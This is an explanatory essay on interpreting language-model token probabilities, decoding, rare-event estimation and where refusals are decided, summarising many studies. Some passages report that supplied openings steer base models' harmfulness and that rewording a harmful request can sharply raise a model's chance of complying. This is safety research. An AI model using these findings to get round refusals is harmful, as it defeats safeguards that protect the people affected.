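All six models in the 2024 comparison are old. Some later models usually begin with the option letter, but others rarely do. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* reports that on MMLU, the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter 85.9% of the time for Qwen-2-7B, but 10.7% for Phi-4-14B and 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

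The remedy in the title is a prefill, text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply. After the prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose to 99.3%, though Phi-4 reached only 41.2%. Prefilling also raised Llama's accuracy by first-token scoring from 63.1% to 68.4%. The 63.1% is surprising because, without the prefill, Llama was about to write something other than a letter on nine questions out of ten. Its ranking of the four letters by probability still contained a good deal of information about the correct answer.

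The likeliest first token is not a reliable guide to a model's answer. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that each quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Each prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers would answer the question correctly and allowed five numbers as replies, from 10 to 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's likeliest first token was a letter. The first tokens of the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $10^{-15}$. In one case the full reply was "A" followed by "50" on the next line, so the model had answered the quoted question before making its forecast.

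Standard software would rescale those tiny probabilities to sum to one and return a plausible-looking forecast. Such forecasts ranked the cases no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.493 across three Qwen3 models. Prefilling the response with text that led into the number raised the average to 0.615. When Guo and colleagues instead deleted the quoted instruction, the letters were no longer the most likely first token on any of the three models, which shows that the instruction had determined the first token.

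A second experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that a low total doesn't always make the score useless. The software library lm-polygraph asks a model whether a proposed answer is correct, labels the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and uses the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. On 500 trivia questions, the Qwen3 models were nearly always about to write a label instead of either word, and "True" and "False" had a combined probability of at most about 0.00000005 in the median case. The probability of "True" alone was worse than chance at identifying correct answers, but comparing it with the probability of "False" at the same position gave an AUROC of 0.860. A low total is a reason to check the score against actual outcomes before trusting or discarding it.

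The same difficulty arises with requests that list no options. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models pick. In the conditions it kept for analysis, the probability that a post-trained model would reply with a bare number ranged from .211 to almost 1. In conditions below its threshold, the probability was much smaller, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefill it was under .0001.

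Surveys are the use where the scoring method may matter most, because there is no correct answer to reveal a mistake. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how particular people had answered questions about politics. They compared eight ways of obtaining the answers. First-token methods could match the others on the larger models, but they did poorly on the smaller ones and produced more invalid answers, especially with models that reason before replying. (For those models, Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning.)

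They also checked whether a method gave the same answer when the options appeared in reverse order or with letters in place of words. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, first-token scoring reached 0.27 on models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. Letting the model write an answer in a fixed format, with only the valid options allowed, reached 0.74. The study measured agreement with human respondents and across formats, not with the models' own free replies, so it doesn't update the mismatch rates from 2024. It does suggest that the choice of method still matters for larger models.

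### When first-token scoring works

One argument for the shortcut is that it takes only one run of the model per question, while a written reply takes one run per token and must then be interpreted. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) still scores multiple-choice questions this way, on the grounds that formatting, capitalization and wordiness easily disrupt the extraction of answers from free text. The 2024 results also offer some support, since agreement rose with model size in Llama 2 and usually rose with stricter instructions.

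A more positive argument comes from short factual questions. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skipped any spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" and measured the entropy $H$ of the 100 likeliest tokens at the first position that carried content. They turned it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 2,000 questions. The first-token score separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten further answers and counting how many agreed in meaning with the original gave an average AUROC of 0.793 and required roughly eleven times as much generation. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67.

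The shortcut works here because the answers are names. A model that is uncertain between Canberra and Sydney has to divide its probability between two different first tokens, because no shared preamble comes before the name. Gabriel and Wang restrict their claim to short answers of this kind and add that the score won't catch falsehoods the model states with confidence.

First-token scoring is reasonable when nearly all the probability is on the first tokens of the permitted answers, each answer has a different first token, and those tokens don't commonly begin anything else. "A" fails the last condition whenever the model might start a sentence with the article. Guo and colleagues treat a median total probability below one half on the permitted answers' first tokens as a warning sign, and they recommend checking the most likely token in the whole vocabulary and what the model writes if it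 continues. Comparing first-token scores with full replies on a sample of the questions would address the remaining doubts.

Prefilling can create these conditions, but it also changes what the score measures. A score taken after "my answer is:" shows which option the model picks when it has to name one immediately. That can be a real disposition and useful to know about in an examination, but the model might answer differently if a user asked the same question and let it explain itself.

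### Does entropy at the first token measure intention?

Some researchers look at the spread of the first-token distribution without asking which token is on top. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, calls the hidden states just before the first token the model's "intention state". The entropy of the next-token distribution at that moment is its "intention entropy":

$$H_{\text{int}} = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

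The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If we count all the unlisted openings in each of the two invented examples as a single token, the value is low where the model is undecided and high where it has settled on what to say, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.

| Question | Entropy of the first token | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tomato a fruit? | 1.9 bits | 0.4 bits |
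| Should the town close the high street? | 0.2 bits | 1.0 bit |

The model puts nearly all its probability on one answer about the tomato and splits it evenly between answers about the high street, but its first token is far more predictable for the high street. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) makes the general point behind the tomato example, that uncertainty between equally good phrasings raises token entropy just as uncertainty about the answer would.

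*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a model is confident about individual tokens but uncertain about the overall meaning. The uncertainty must still appear somewhere in the reply, because the entropies at each position, averaged over the possible replies, add up to the entropy of the whole text. In the high-street case it appears at the second token. But if the reply has fifty tokens and every token after the second is certain, the average is only about 0.02 bits per token, which looks like high confidence. The usual alternative is semantic entropy, the entropy of complete answers grouped by meaning.

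Vera's own experiments also give little reason to equate the measure with indecision. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from three tests, either directly or after an instruction to think step by step. The instruction lowered the entropy for Mistral and raised it for Llama, yet it made both models more accurate on free-response arithmetic and less accurate on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. The entropy also only weakly predicted which questions a model would get right.

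Vera therefore interprets the entropy as a measure of "local generative dispersion", or how widely the probability is spread at that one position, and warns that small changes to the end of the prompt can shift it. For multiple-choice questions, Vera suggests calculating the entropy over the option letters alone, though the stored data didn't allow this. Vera explicitly does not claim that language models have conscious intentions.

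The tomato question shows this sensitivity to wording. If the user added "Answer yes or no", the probability of "Yes" might rise to .92 and that of "No" to .08. The entropy would fall from 1.9 bits to 0.4, although the model would be no more certain about tomatoes.

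## If the next token is drawn at random, which one did the model mean?

Chatbots usually draw each token at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of .97 and "Sydney" .03 (invented figures). The program then writes "Sydney" about three times in a hundred. Many people would say that the model meant "Canberra" and the draw was unlucky. This assumes that one candidate had a special status before the draw, presumably because it was the most probable.

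### How a program picks a token

Greedy decoding always gives the same text for the same prompt, while sampling can give a different one each time. A temperature $t$ changes the probabilities before the draw by dividing every logit:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

The table shows what happens to three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
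| Temperature 2 | .51 | .31 | .19 |
| Temperature 1 | .67 | .24 | .09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | .87 | .12 | .02 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of .9 | .73 | .27 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Cut-offs remove unlikely tokens. A top-k cut-off keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed the top-p cut-off, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. After either cut-off, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the example, the two most probable tokens have a combined probability of .91, so a top-p of .9 removes the third.

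Developers use cut-offs because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each get a little probability, and together they turn up too often. If their combined probability is .01 at every position, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has some probability in the true distribution of language. Without a cut-off, a strange token may come from the model's errors in estimating that distribution, and may be one that no writer would use there.

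### Is the likeliest token the one the model means?

There is some reason to treat the most probable token as the one the model meant. Temperature changes the probabilities but never their order, so the top token doesn't depend on a setting that someone else controls. For a one-word answer, the top token is also the best guess if the distribution is right, just as heads is the best guess for a coin biased toward heads.

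The idea that the model meant the top candidate works much less well for longer text. Suppose a reply has fifty tokens and the top candidate has a probability of .8 at every position. On average, ten tokens will not be the top candidate, and almost no reply will consist only of top candidates. If the idea were right, nearly every reply would contain many mistakes, including replies that read well.

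Choosing the top token each time may not even produce the most probable reply. Suppose a user asks about a film and the model has five possible replies, each two tokens long (the figures are again invented).

| Reply | First token | Second token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather slow" | .6 | .5 | .30 | .46 |
| "Rather dull" | .6 | .3 | .18 | .16 |
| "Rather flat" | .6 | .2 | .12 | .07 |
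| "Not bad" | .4 | .9 | .36 | .30 |
| "Not good" | .4 | .1 | .04 | .004 |

Greedy decoding takes "Rather" and then "slow", which gives a reply with a probability of .30. It misses the most probable reply, "Not bad", at .36. But "Not bad" is the only favourable reply, and the other four have a total probability of .64, so the most probable reply is favourable even though a reply drawn at random will probably not be.

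Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes "Rather slow" the most probable reply. Temperature can change which whole reply is most probable, even though it can't change which token is most probable at a given position. "The likeliest thing to say" could refer to the likeliest token, reply or meaning, and these can give different answers.

### The most probable text

Machine translation researchers faced this problem before ChatGPT. Their systems also produced a distribution over the next token, and most people assumed that the best translation was the most probable one. Finding it is hard because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible outputs of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) described a search that is guaranteed to find it. Adding a token always lowers the probability of a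 text, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

They ran this search on a model translating 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation 73.6% of the time, yet it scored 29.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored 2.1.

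An empty output can be the most probable one because its probability has only one factor. If the model gives a probability of .001 to stopping immediately and .7 to each token of a good twenty-token translation, the translation's probability is $0.7^{20}$, or about .0008. The empty output is then more probable than the translation, yet it would appear only about once in a thousand draws.

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for these results, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on searching for the single most probable output (the mode). They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence. For sentences like those in the training data, the distinct translations in each sample covered a combined 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the languages. No single translation could represent a distribution spread so widely, and they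 called the mode "essentially arbitrary". The random draws also matched human translations reasonably well in length and word choice, and did so better than beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution, but it examines what causes bad modes and how to make use of the search despite them.

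Holtzman and colleagues tested open-ended generation by having GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of passages written by people. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another, which contributed to the loops. Sampling without a cut-off caused few loops but often produced incoherent text. Text sampled with a top-p of .95 came closest to human text in how predictable it was to the model.

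People's words were, on average, much less probable than the words beam search chose. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a writer with something to say will regularly choose words that even an excellent predictor would consider improbable. The most probable word is then a poor guide to what the writer means, and a model that imitates writers well will reproduce this gap between the probable word and the intended one.

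More recently, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small model, with 8 million parameters, that had learned to write children's stories. Some of its strangest outputs repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave these passages a high probability, though no person would write them.

None of these studies searched for the most probable reply of a current chat assistant. Training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on fewer replies, so an assistant's most probable reply may have a higher probability and read better than GPT-2's did. That reply would then be more representative of what the assistant writes, but it wouldn't have a special status among the replies the assistant could write.

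### Does the tendency belong to the network or to the sampler?

A network needs a decoding rule to produce text, so Wagner and Abend define a predictor as a distribution combined with a decision function. The same network is therefore one predictor with greedy decoding and another with random sampling.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) similarly describes a base model as one part of a simulator that can play many characters. The simulator also includes the sampling procedure and the user interface. Before a draw, many characters are consistent with the text, and the draw "collapses" the possible next tokens to one. On this account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, so it can't have meant either "Canberra" or "Sydney". The argument covers only base models and leaves open whether further training could change the answer.

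The choice of decoding rule can greatly change what we conclude about a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five post-trained models. They took the greedy reply to each request, then drew 10,000 replies at temperature 1 and used another model to judge them. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful reply.

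| Model | Greedy reply | At least once in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The threshold in the last column is easy to meet. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply each time, 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding but differ by ten percentage points under repeated sampling.

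We can resolve much of the ambiguity by specifying the sampler when we say what a network tends to do. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and we still call solubility a property of the sugar, as long as we name the liquid. Similarly, a network can give harmful replies to a request in 1% of draws at temperature 1 and never under greedy decoding, and both tendencies are properties of the network.

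The sampling settings still have to match the claim. With a top-p of .9, only "Canberra" would remain in the opening example, so the chatbot could never write "Sydney" at that point. Someone who wants to know what users will see should measure the network with the sampler that the service uses. Someone studying the network itself would naturally use the training temperature without cut-offs.

### Slips of the tongue and deliberate coin tosses

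An unlucky draw looks a little like a slip of the tongue, but it involves no failure to carry out a choice. Someone who knows the capital of Australia might say "Sydney" and then correct it. We call this a slip because the speaker had settled on "Canberra" but said something else. When a program draws "Sydney" from a distribution that gives it a 3% probability, the sampler is working correctly, and it would be faulty if it never drew "Sydney".

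The distribution also contains no record of a chosen word that we could compare with the word on the page. A state deeper in the network might contain one, but we can't infer that from the figure of .97. The comparison to a slip of the tongue is more apt if the reply continues "Sydney, sorry, Canberra". But after the same draw, the reply could instead continue with an explanation of why Sydney is the capital.

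We could instead compare the draw with a deliberately random choice. A penalty taker in football might decide to shoot left 60% of the time and toss a weighted coin before each kick, so that the goalkeeper can't predict the direction. A shot to the right wouldn't be a slip, because the player intends to follow the procedure and, once the coin has landed, intends to shoot right. Either direction is consistent with the player's chosen odds, just as any token the model might draw is consistent with its distribution.

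But a player who randomises a move chooses both the odds and the coin for a reason. With a language model, a developer or user chooses the sampler and temperature, and pretraining sets the odds to match frequencies in text, whether or not those odds serve any purpose in the conversation. Randomising also makes little sense for statements of fact. Someone who is 97% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra will say Canberra every time they are asked.

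The comparison fits best when a user asks for something random, such as a number from 1 to 10. A model might have learned to spread its probability evenly across the possible answers. Even then, Wagner and Abend think it would be more natural for the model to state the odds in words than to reproduce them through its token probabilities.

Both comparisons depend on a commitment to either a word or a procedure. An intention would have to include such a commitment, and the probabilities alone don't reveal one. But we can describe what they do reveal without deciding which word the model meant.

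### A disposition with a chance attached

Some dispositions show themselves every time the conditions are right, but others do so only with a certain probability. A radioactive atom may have a 50% chance of decaying within the next hour, and it has that chance whether or not it decays. Philosophers often call such a chance a propensity. On the dispositional reading, the chatbot has a propensity of .97 to write "Canberra" and .03 to write "Sydney", given this prompt and this sampler. Either word results from the same disposition. Drawing "Sydney" doesn't show that the .97 was wrong, just as one decay doesn't show that an atom was unusually unstable.

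The chance in the atom is its own, while the chance in the chatbot comes from the program's random-number generator. Given the same text, the network returns the same distribution every time, apart from small numerical differences. The network itself is therefore disposed to produce those probabilities reliably, and only the network and sampler together have a chance of writing "Sydney".

The distribution gives the exact probability of each possible next token. But a model can recommend rejecting a business plan in many different replies, far too many to add up their probabilities. Researchers instead generate a sample of complete replies (rollouts) and count how many reject the plan. If 30 of 100 do, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. This estimate is less precise than the probability that the first word is "Unfortunately", but it describes the model's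 behaviour better.

The chance of a rejection also changes as the reply grows. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, define a function $\psi$ for the probability that a reply with a given beginning will eventually show some behaviour. As in the tomato example, the value of $\psi$ at any point is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by each token's probability.

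Suppose a chatbot insults users only in replies that open with "Honestly". It gives that opening a probability of 0.001, and 1% of the replies that begin with it contain an insult. Before the first token, the chance of an insult is $0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$. If the program draws "Honestly", the chance rises a thousandfold, to 0.01. The first distribution gives the probability of "Honestly" but not the chance that an insult will follow it.

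Computing $\psi$ before the first token would tell us the model's exact tendency without generating any text. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that computing that value already means solving the original estimation problem. Although the network and sampler fix the tendency from the start, we can't read it from the next-token distribution at one position.

### Estimating rare replies

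A tendency can matter even if it almost never appears in a model's output. If a chatbot does something in one of 100,000 replies, a test with 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of finding no cases, but a million replies will contain ten on average. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

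Finding no cases only sets a rough upper limit on how often they occur. If 10,000 replies contain no cases, we can exclude rates above about three in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but a rate of one in 100,000 is still possible. Researchers therefore look for ways to find rare cases with fewer replies.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which a second model that shows the behaviour more often generates the replies. Each reply $y_i$ then gets a weight equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

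$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ is the model under study, $q$ is the second model, and $h$ is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. If the second model writes a harmful reply a thousand times as often as the model under study does, that reply counts as one thousandth of a case. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

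Liu and colleagues sample only from the model under study. Their method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups. It then copies replies in groups with few replies, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They tested this on a small story-writing model with an opening about a girl and a strange cabinet. In about a million ordinary draws, a toxic story had a probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. With 14,336 draws per run, the best-performing version of the method gave an average estimate of $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$.

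Individual runs varied widely around this average, with a standard deviation of $2.00 \times 10^{-5}$, which is larger than the average itself. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have done worse, since 84% of runs would have found no toxic story. The method worked better when it grouped unfinished stories early on by the model's hidden states than when it grouped them throughout by how toxic the text already was.

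Rare behaviour can also occur without random draws. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study greedy decoding, where the same prompt always leads to the same token. They ask how often a randomly chosen prompt would make a particular token the most probable, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. This frequency depends on which prompts people send as well as on the network. They also warn that some estimation methods return exactly zero for the rarest cases, which could make an unlikely output look impossible.

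In practice, both prompts and draws vary. If the chance of some behaviour after prompt $i$ is $p_i$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replies to different prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a few prompts with unusually high chances of a harmful output often account for much of the risk. They fitted a trend to the ten highest values in a small test and used it to predict the highest values in a much larger set of prompts. When they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because a single run of the model provides it. That probability is exact, but it leaves out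 the other ways of giving the same harmful answer, which Angell and colleagues wanted to include.

Angell and colleagues also tested how far a model's tendency to give a harmful reply persists when the request is reworded. They had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewrites sometimes changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance was about one in a million, but when they asked "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", it was 19%.

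This was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so it isn't typical. But a disposition to refuse a kind of request should survive rewording, and Phi-4's near-certain refusal of the original question did not. The one-in-a-million figure describes a disposition towards that exact prompt, and reading it as the model's attitude to the topic would be a serious mistake.

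## Is a refusal settled in the first few tokens?

If the first few tokens ever settle the rest of a reply, they should do so in refusals, which open far more uniformly than answers to multiple-choice questions. Results from Phi-4 show that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a refusal. But for any one wording, the outcome might still be fixed by the time the model has written its first words, or even earlier.

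### Stock openings

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety test. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

To find out what post-training had changed, they compared chat models with their base models one position at a time. Both models read the same text $y_{<k}$ after the request $x$, and the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at position $k$ is

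$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the chat model gives a refusal opening a probability of .9 and the base model gives it .1, the divergence is about 1.76 (counting everything else as a single token). If the chat model gives some later word .6 and the base model gives it .5, the divergence is only 0.02. Qi and colleagues measured $D_k$ along ready-made harmful answers and found that it was much larger at the first few tokens than further in. Training had mostly changed how replies begin.

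"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" traces this reliance on the first few tokens to how developers train for safety. People who write sample answers don't start to help and then refuse, so the model gets no examples of that. In reward training, once nearly all the model's replies start with a refusal, developers can reward or penalize very few replies that start any other way.

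In their most informative experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote the first words of the base models' replies, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the results were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

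With the longest of these openings, the base models were about as safe as the chat models, which gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without a supplied opening. The judge assessed only harm, so a rambling, unhelpful reply would also count as safe. Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the opening. If it raised the probability of "I apologize, but I cannot" to .96 in the Llama base model and changed nothing after it, at least 94% of the replies (.96 × .979) would be harmless.

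This result favours the reading on which the distribution describes only how texts continue. Left to themselves, the base models complied with most of the requests, so they had no general disposition to refuse them. The researchers chose the opening, so no state inside the model can have produced both the opening and the sentences after it, as an intention would have to. The sentences followed because text that begins "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom goes on to provide what someone asked for. Qi and colleagues call this a natural pattern in language that a model should already have learned in pretraining. Other openings can push the outcome the other way, as we would also expect of a program that continues whatever text it has. (Whether a model can tell that someone else wrote its opening is a separate question.)

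But the experiment doesn't explain why a chat model writes "I cannot" after a harmful request and not after a request for a recipe. Something in the model must differ between the two requests before it writes the first token, and training must have linked that difference to the refusal's opening words.

Models released after 2024 still use the stock phrases, although the phrases are less universal than the figures of 96% suggest. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, studied seven chat models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began 87 of its 91 refusals of plainly harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but I". On a wider set of 2,650 prompts, which included harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones that look harmless, a list of known refusal openings missed 20.3% of the same model's refusals and 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Most of the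 missed refusals opened by deflecting, by objecting or with unfamiliar wording, and only 4.3% began as if to comply and declined later. A measure that adds up the probabilities of listed openings would therefore miss many of these replies, even though the model was refusing from the start.

### When the first token gives no hint

Howard and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In all seven models, it predicted whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. They also used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's hidden state into a next-token distribution. In Qwen2.5, it showed "sorry" becoming the leading candidate only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. Information about a coming refusal need not be encoded as a refusal word.

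In an ordinary chat model, the reply starts straight after the prompt, so a classifier that predicts the refusal is mostly predicting the next few tokens. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often hundreds of words long, before it answers the user. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies to harmful requests from two small reasoning models and found that the vast majority began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including replies that ended in a refusal.

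Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured how well a model's hidden state at this point predicts refusal. They gave four reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which resembled harmful requests. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers judged it to be one. They then trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be a refusal from the final-layer hidden state at the first token of the reasoning. As a control, they trained a second probe that received only the identity of that token. The table gives the AUROC for all the prompts together.

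| Model | From the hidden state | From the token's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |

These figures overstate how well the probe predicts refusals, because a probe that only separated harmful prompts from harmless ones would already do well on the combined set. Within each pool of prompts, the probe on the hidden state still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other answers) of 76% to 88%. The token itself was nearly useless, since a word like "Okay" can't distinguish refusals from other answers if the model starts almost all its reasoning with it.

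Whether a model will refuse can therefore be largely predictable at a position where neither the written token nor the most likely one gives any sign of it. The full distribution probably contains the information, because turning the final hidden state into logits usually loses very little. But the signs of a coming refusal may be small differences in probability among tokens the model would almost never write, and someone looking only at the most likely tokens would miss them.

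Ri and colleagues also trained probes at twenty positions in the prompt. The probes predicted poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. Once the reasoning began, the hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual answers became harder to tell apart, and they separated again as the reasoning finished. Hidden states in the middle of the reasoning must also encode the content of the current sentence, which may be enough to explain why they were harder to tell apart there.

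### Does the reasoning change the outcome?

A prediction made at the first token could still be wrong later, so Ri and colleagues looked at what happens when a model reasons from the same beginning more than once. For each prompt they generated eight pieces of reasoning, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the continuation variance is

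$$\mathbb{E}\left[4q(1-q)\right]$$

averaged over the pieces of reasoning. It is 0 when all the answers agree. If the answers split four to four, $4q(1-q)$ is 1, and if one of the eight differs from the others, it is about 0.44. Eight tosses of a fair coin give 0.875 on average and not 1, because they rarely split exactly in half.

In all four models, the continuation variance was below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further after that. At the 20% point, most beginnings already led to one outcome. But 0.2 is an average, and it would also result if the outcome was fixed for four beginnings in five and a coin toss for the fifth. The measure also compares only answers that share a beginning, so it would be zero at both points even if every answer complied after 20% of the reasoning and every answer refused after all of it.

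Ri and colleagues drew 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning switched on and 32 with it switched off. The majority outcome was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the pool of prompts. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made a model better at refusing harmful requests or at answering harmless ones, but never both.

Ri and colleagues also examined passages that read like deliberation, in which the model first leans towards refusing and then towards helping, or the reverse. Three other language models labelled which way each sentence leaned. Such swings occurred in only 15% to 34% of the pieces of reasoning. They cut the text just before and just after each swing and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. In about 74% of the swings, at least 95 of the 100 answers already agreed. For instance, the reasoning might suggest that the user could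 be a nurse with a legitimate need, although 98 of 100 answers would be refusals both before and after that thought.

Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The rest nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the deliberation is sometimes real, but much less often than a reader of the reasoning would think.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that on the prompts they tested, refusal was not wholly settled before the reasoning began. They generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, chosen to include borderline requests, and then five answers from each complete piece of reasoning. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If all the answers after one piece of reasoning score 0 and all the answers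 after another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each group. Fixing the reasoning greatly reduced the standard deviation in all four models they studied, to 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B.

The two results are compatible. A model might always refuse 40 of 100 prompts, always answer another 40, and refuse the remaining 20 half the time, depending on how its reasoning goes. A probe that recognises the clear cases and gives the other 20 a middling score would reach an AUROC of 0.98 and predict 90% of the outcomes correctly. That is better than most of the figures Ri and colleagues report, even though the outcome is still undecided for a fifth of the prompts. Ri and colleagues also point out that early predictability may be harmless, because some requests are clear enough to need no thought.

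Yamaguchi and colleagues then took prompts where the reasoning determined whether the model refused, and looked for the point at which the outcome was settled. After each successive sentence of the reasoning, they regenerated the rest of the reply ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. One opening sentence could lead to refusal every time, while another with almost the same meaning led to compliance nearly every time. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on the same larger model's output. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled gradually.

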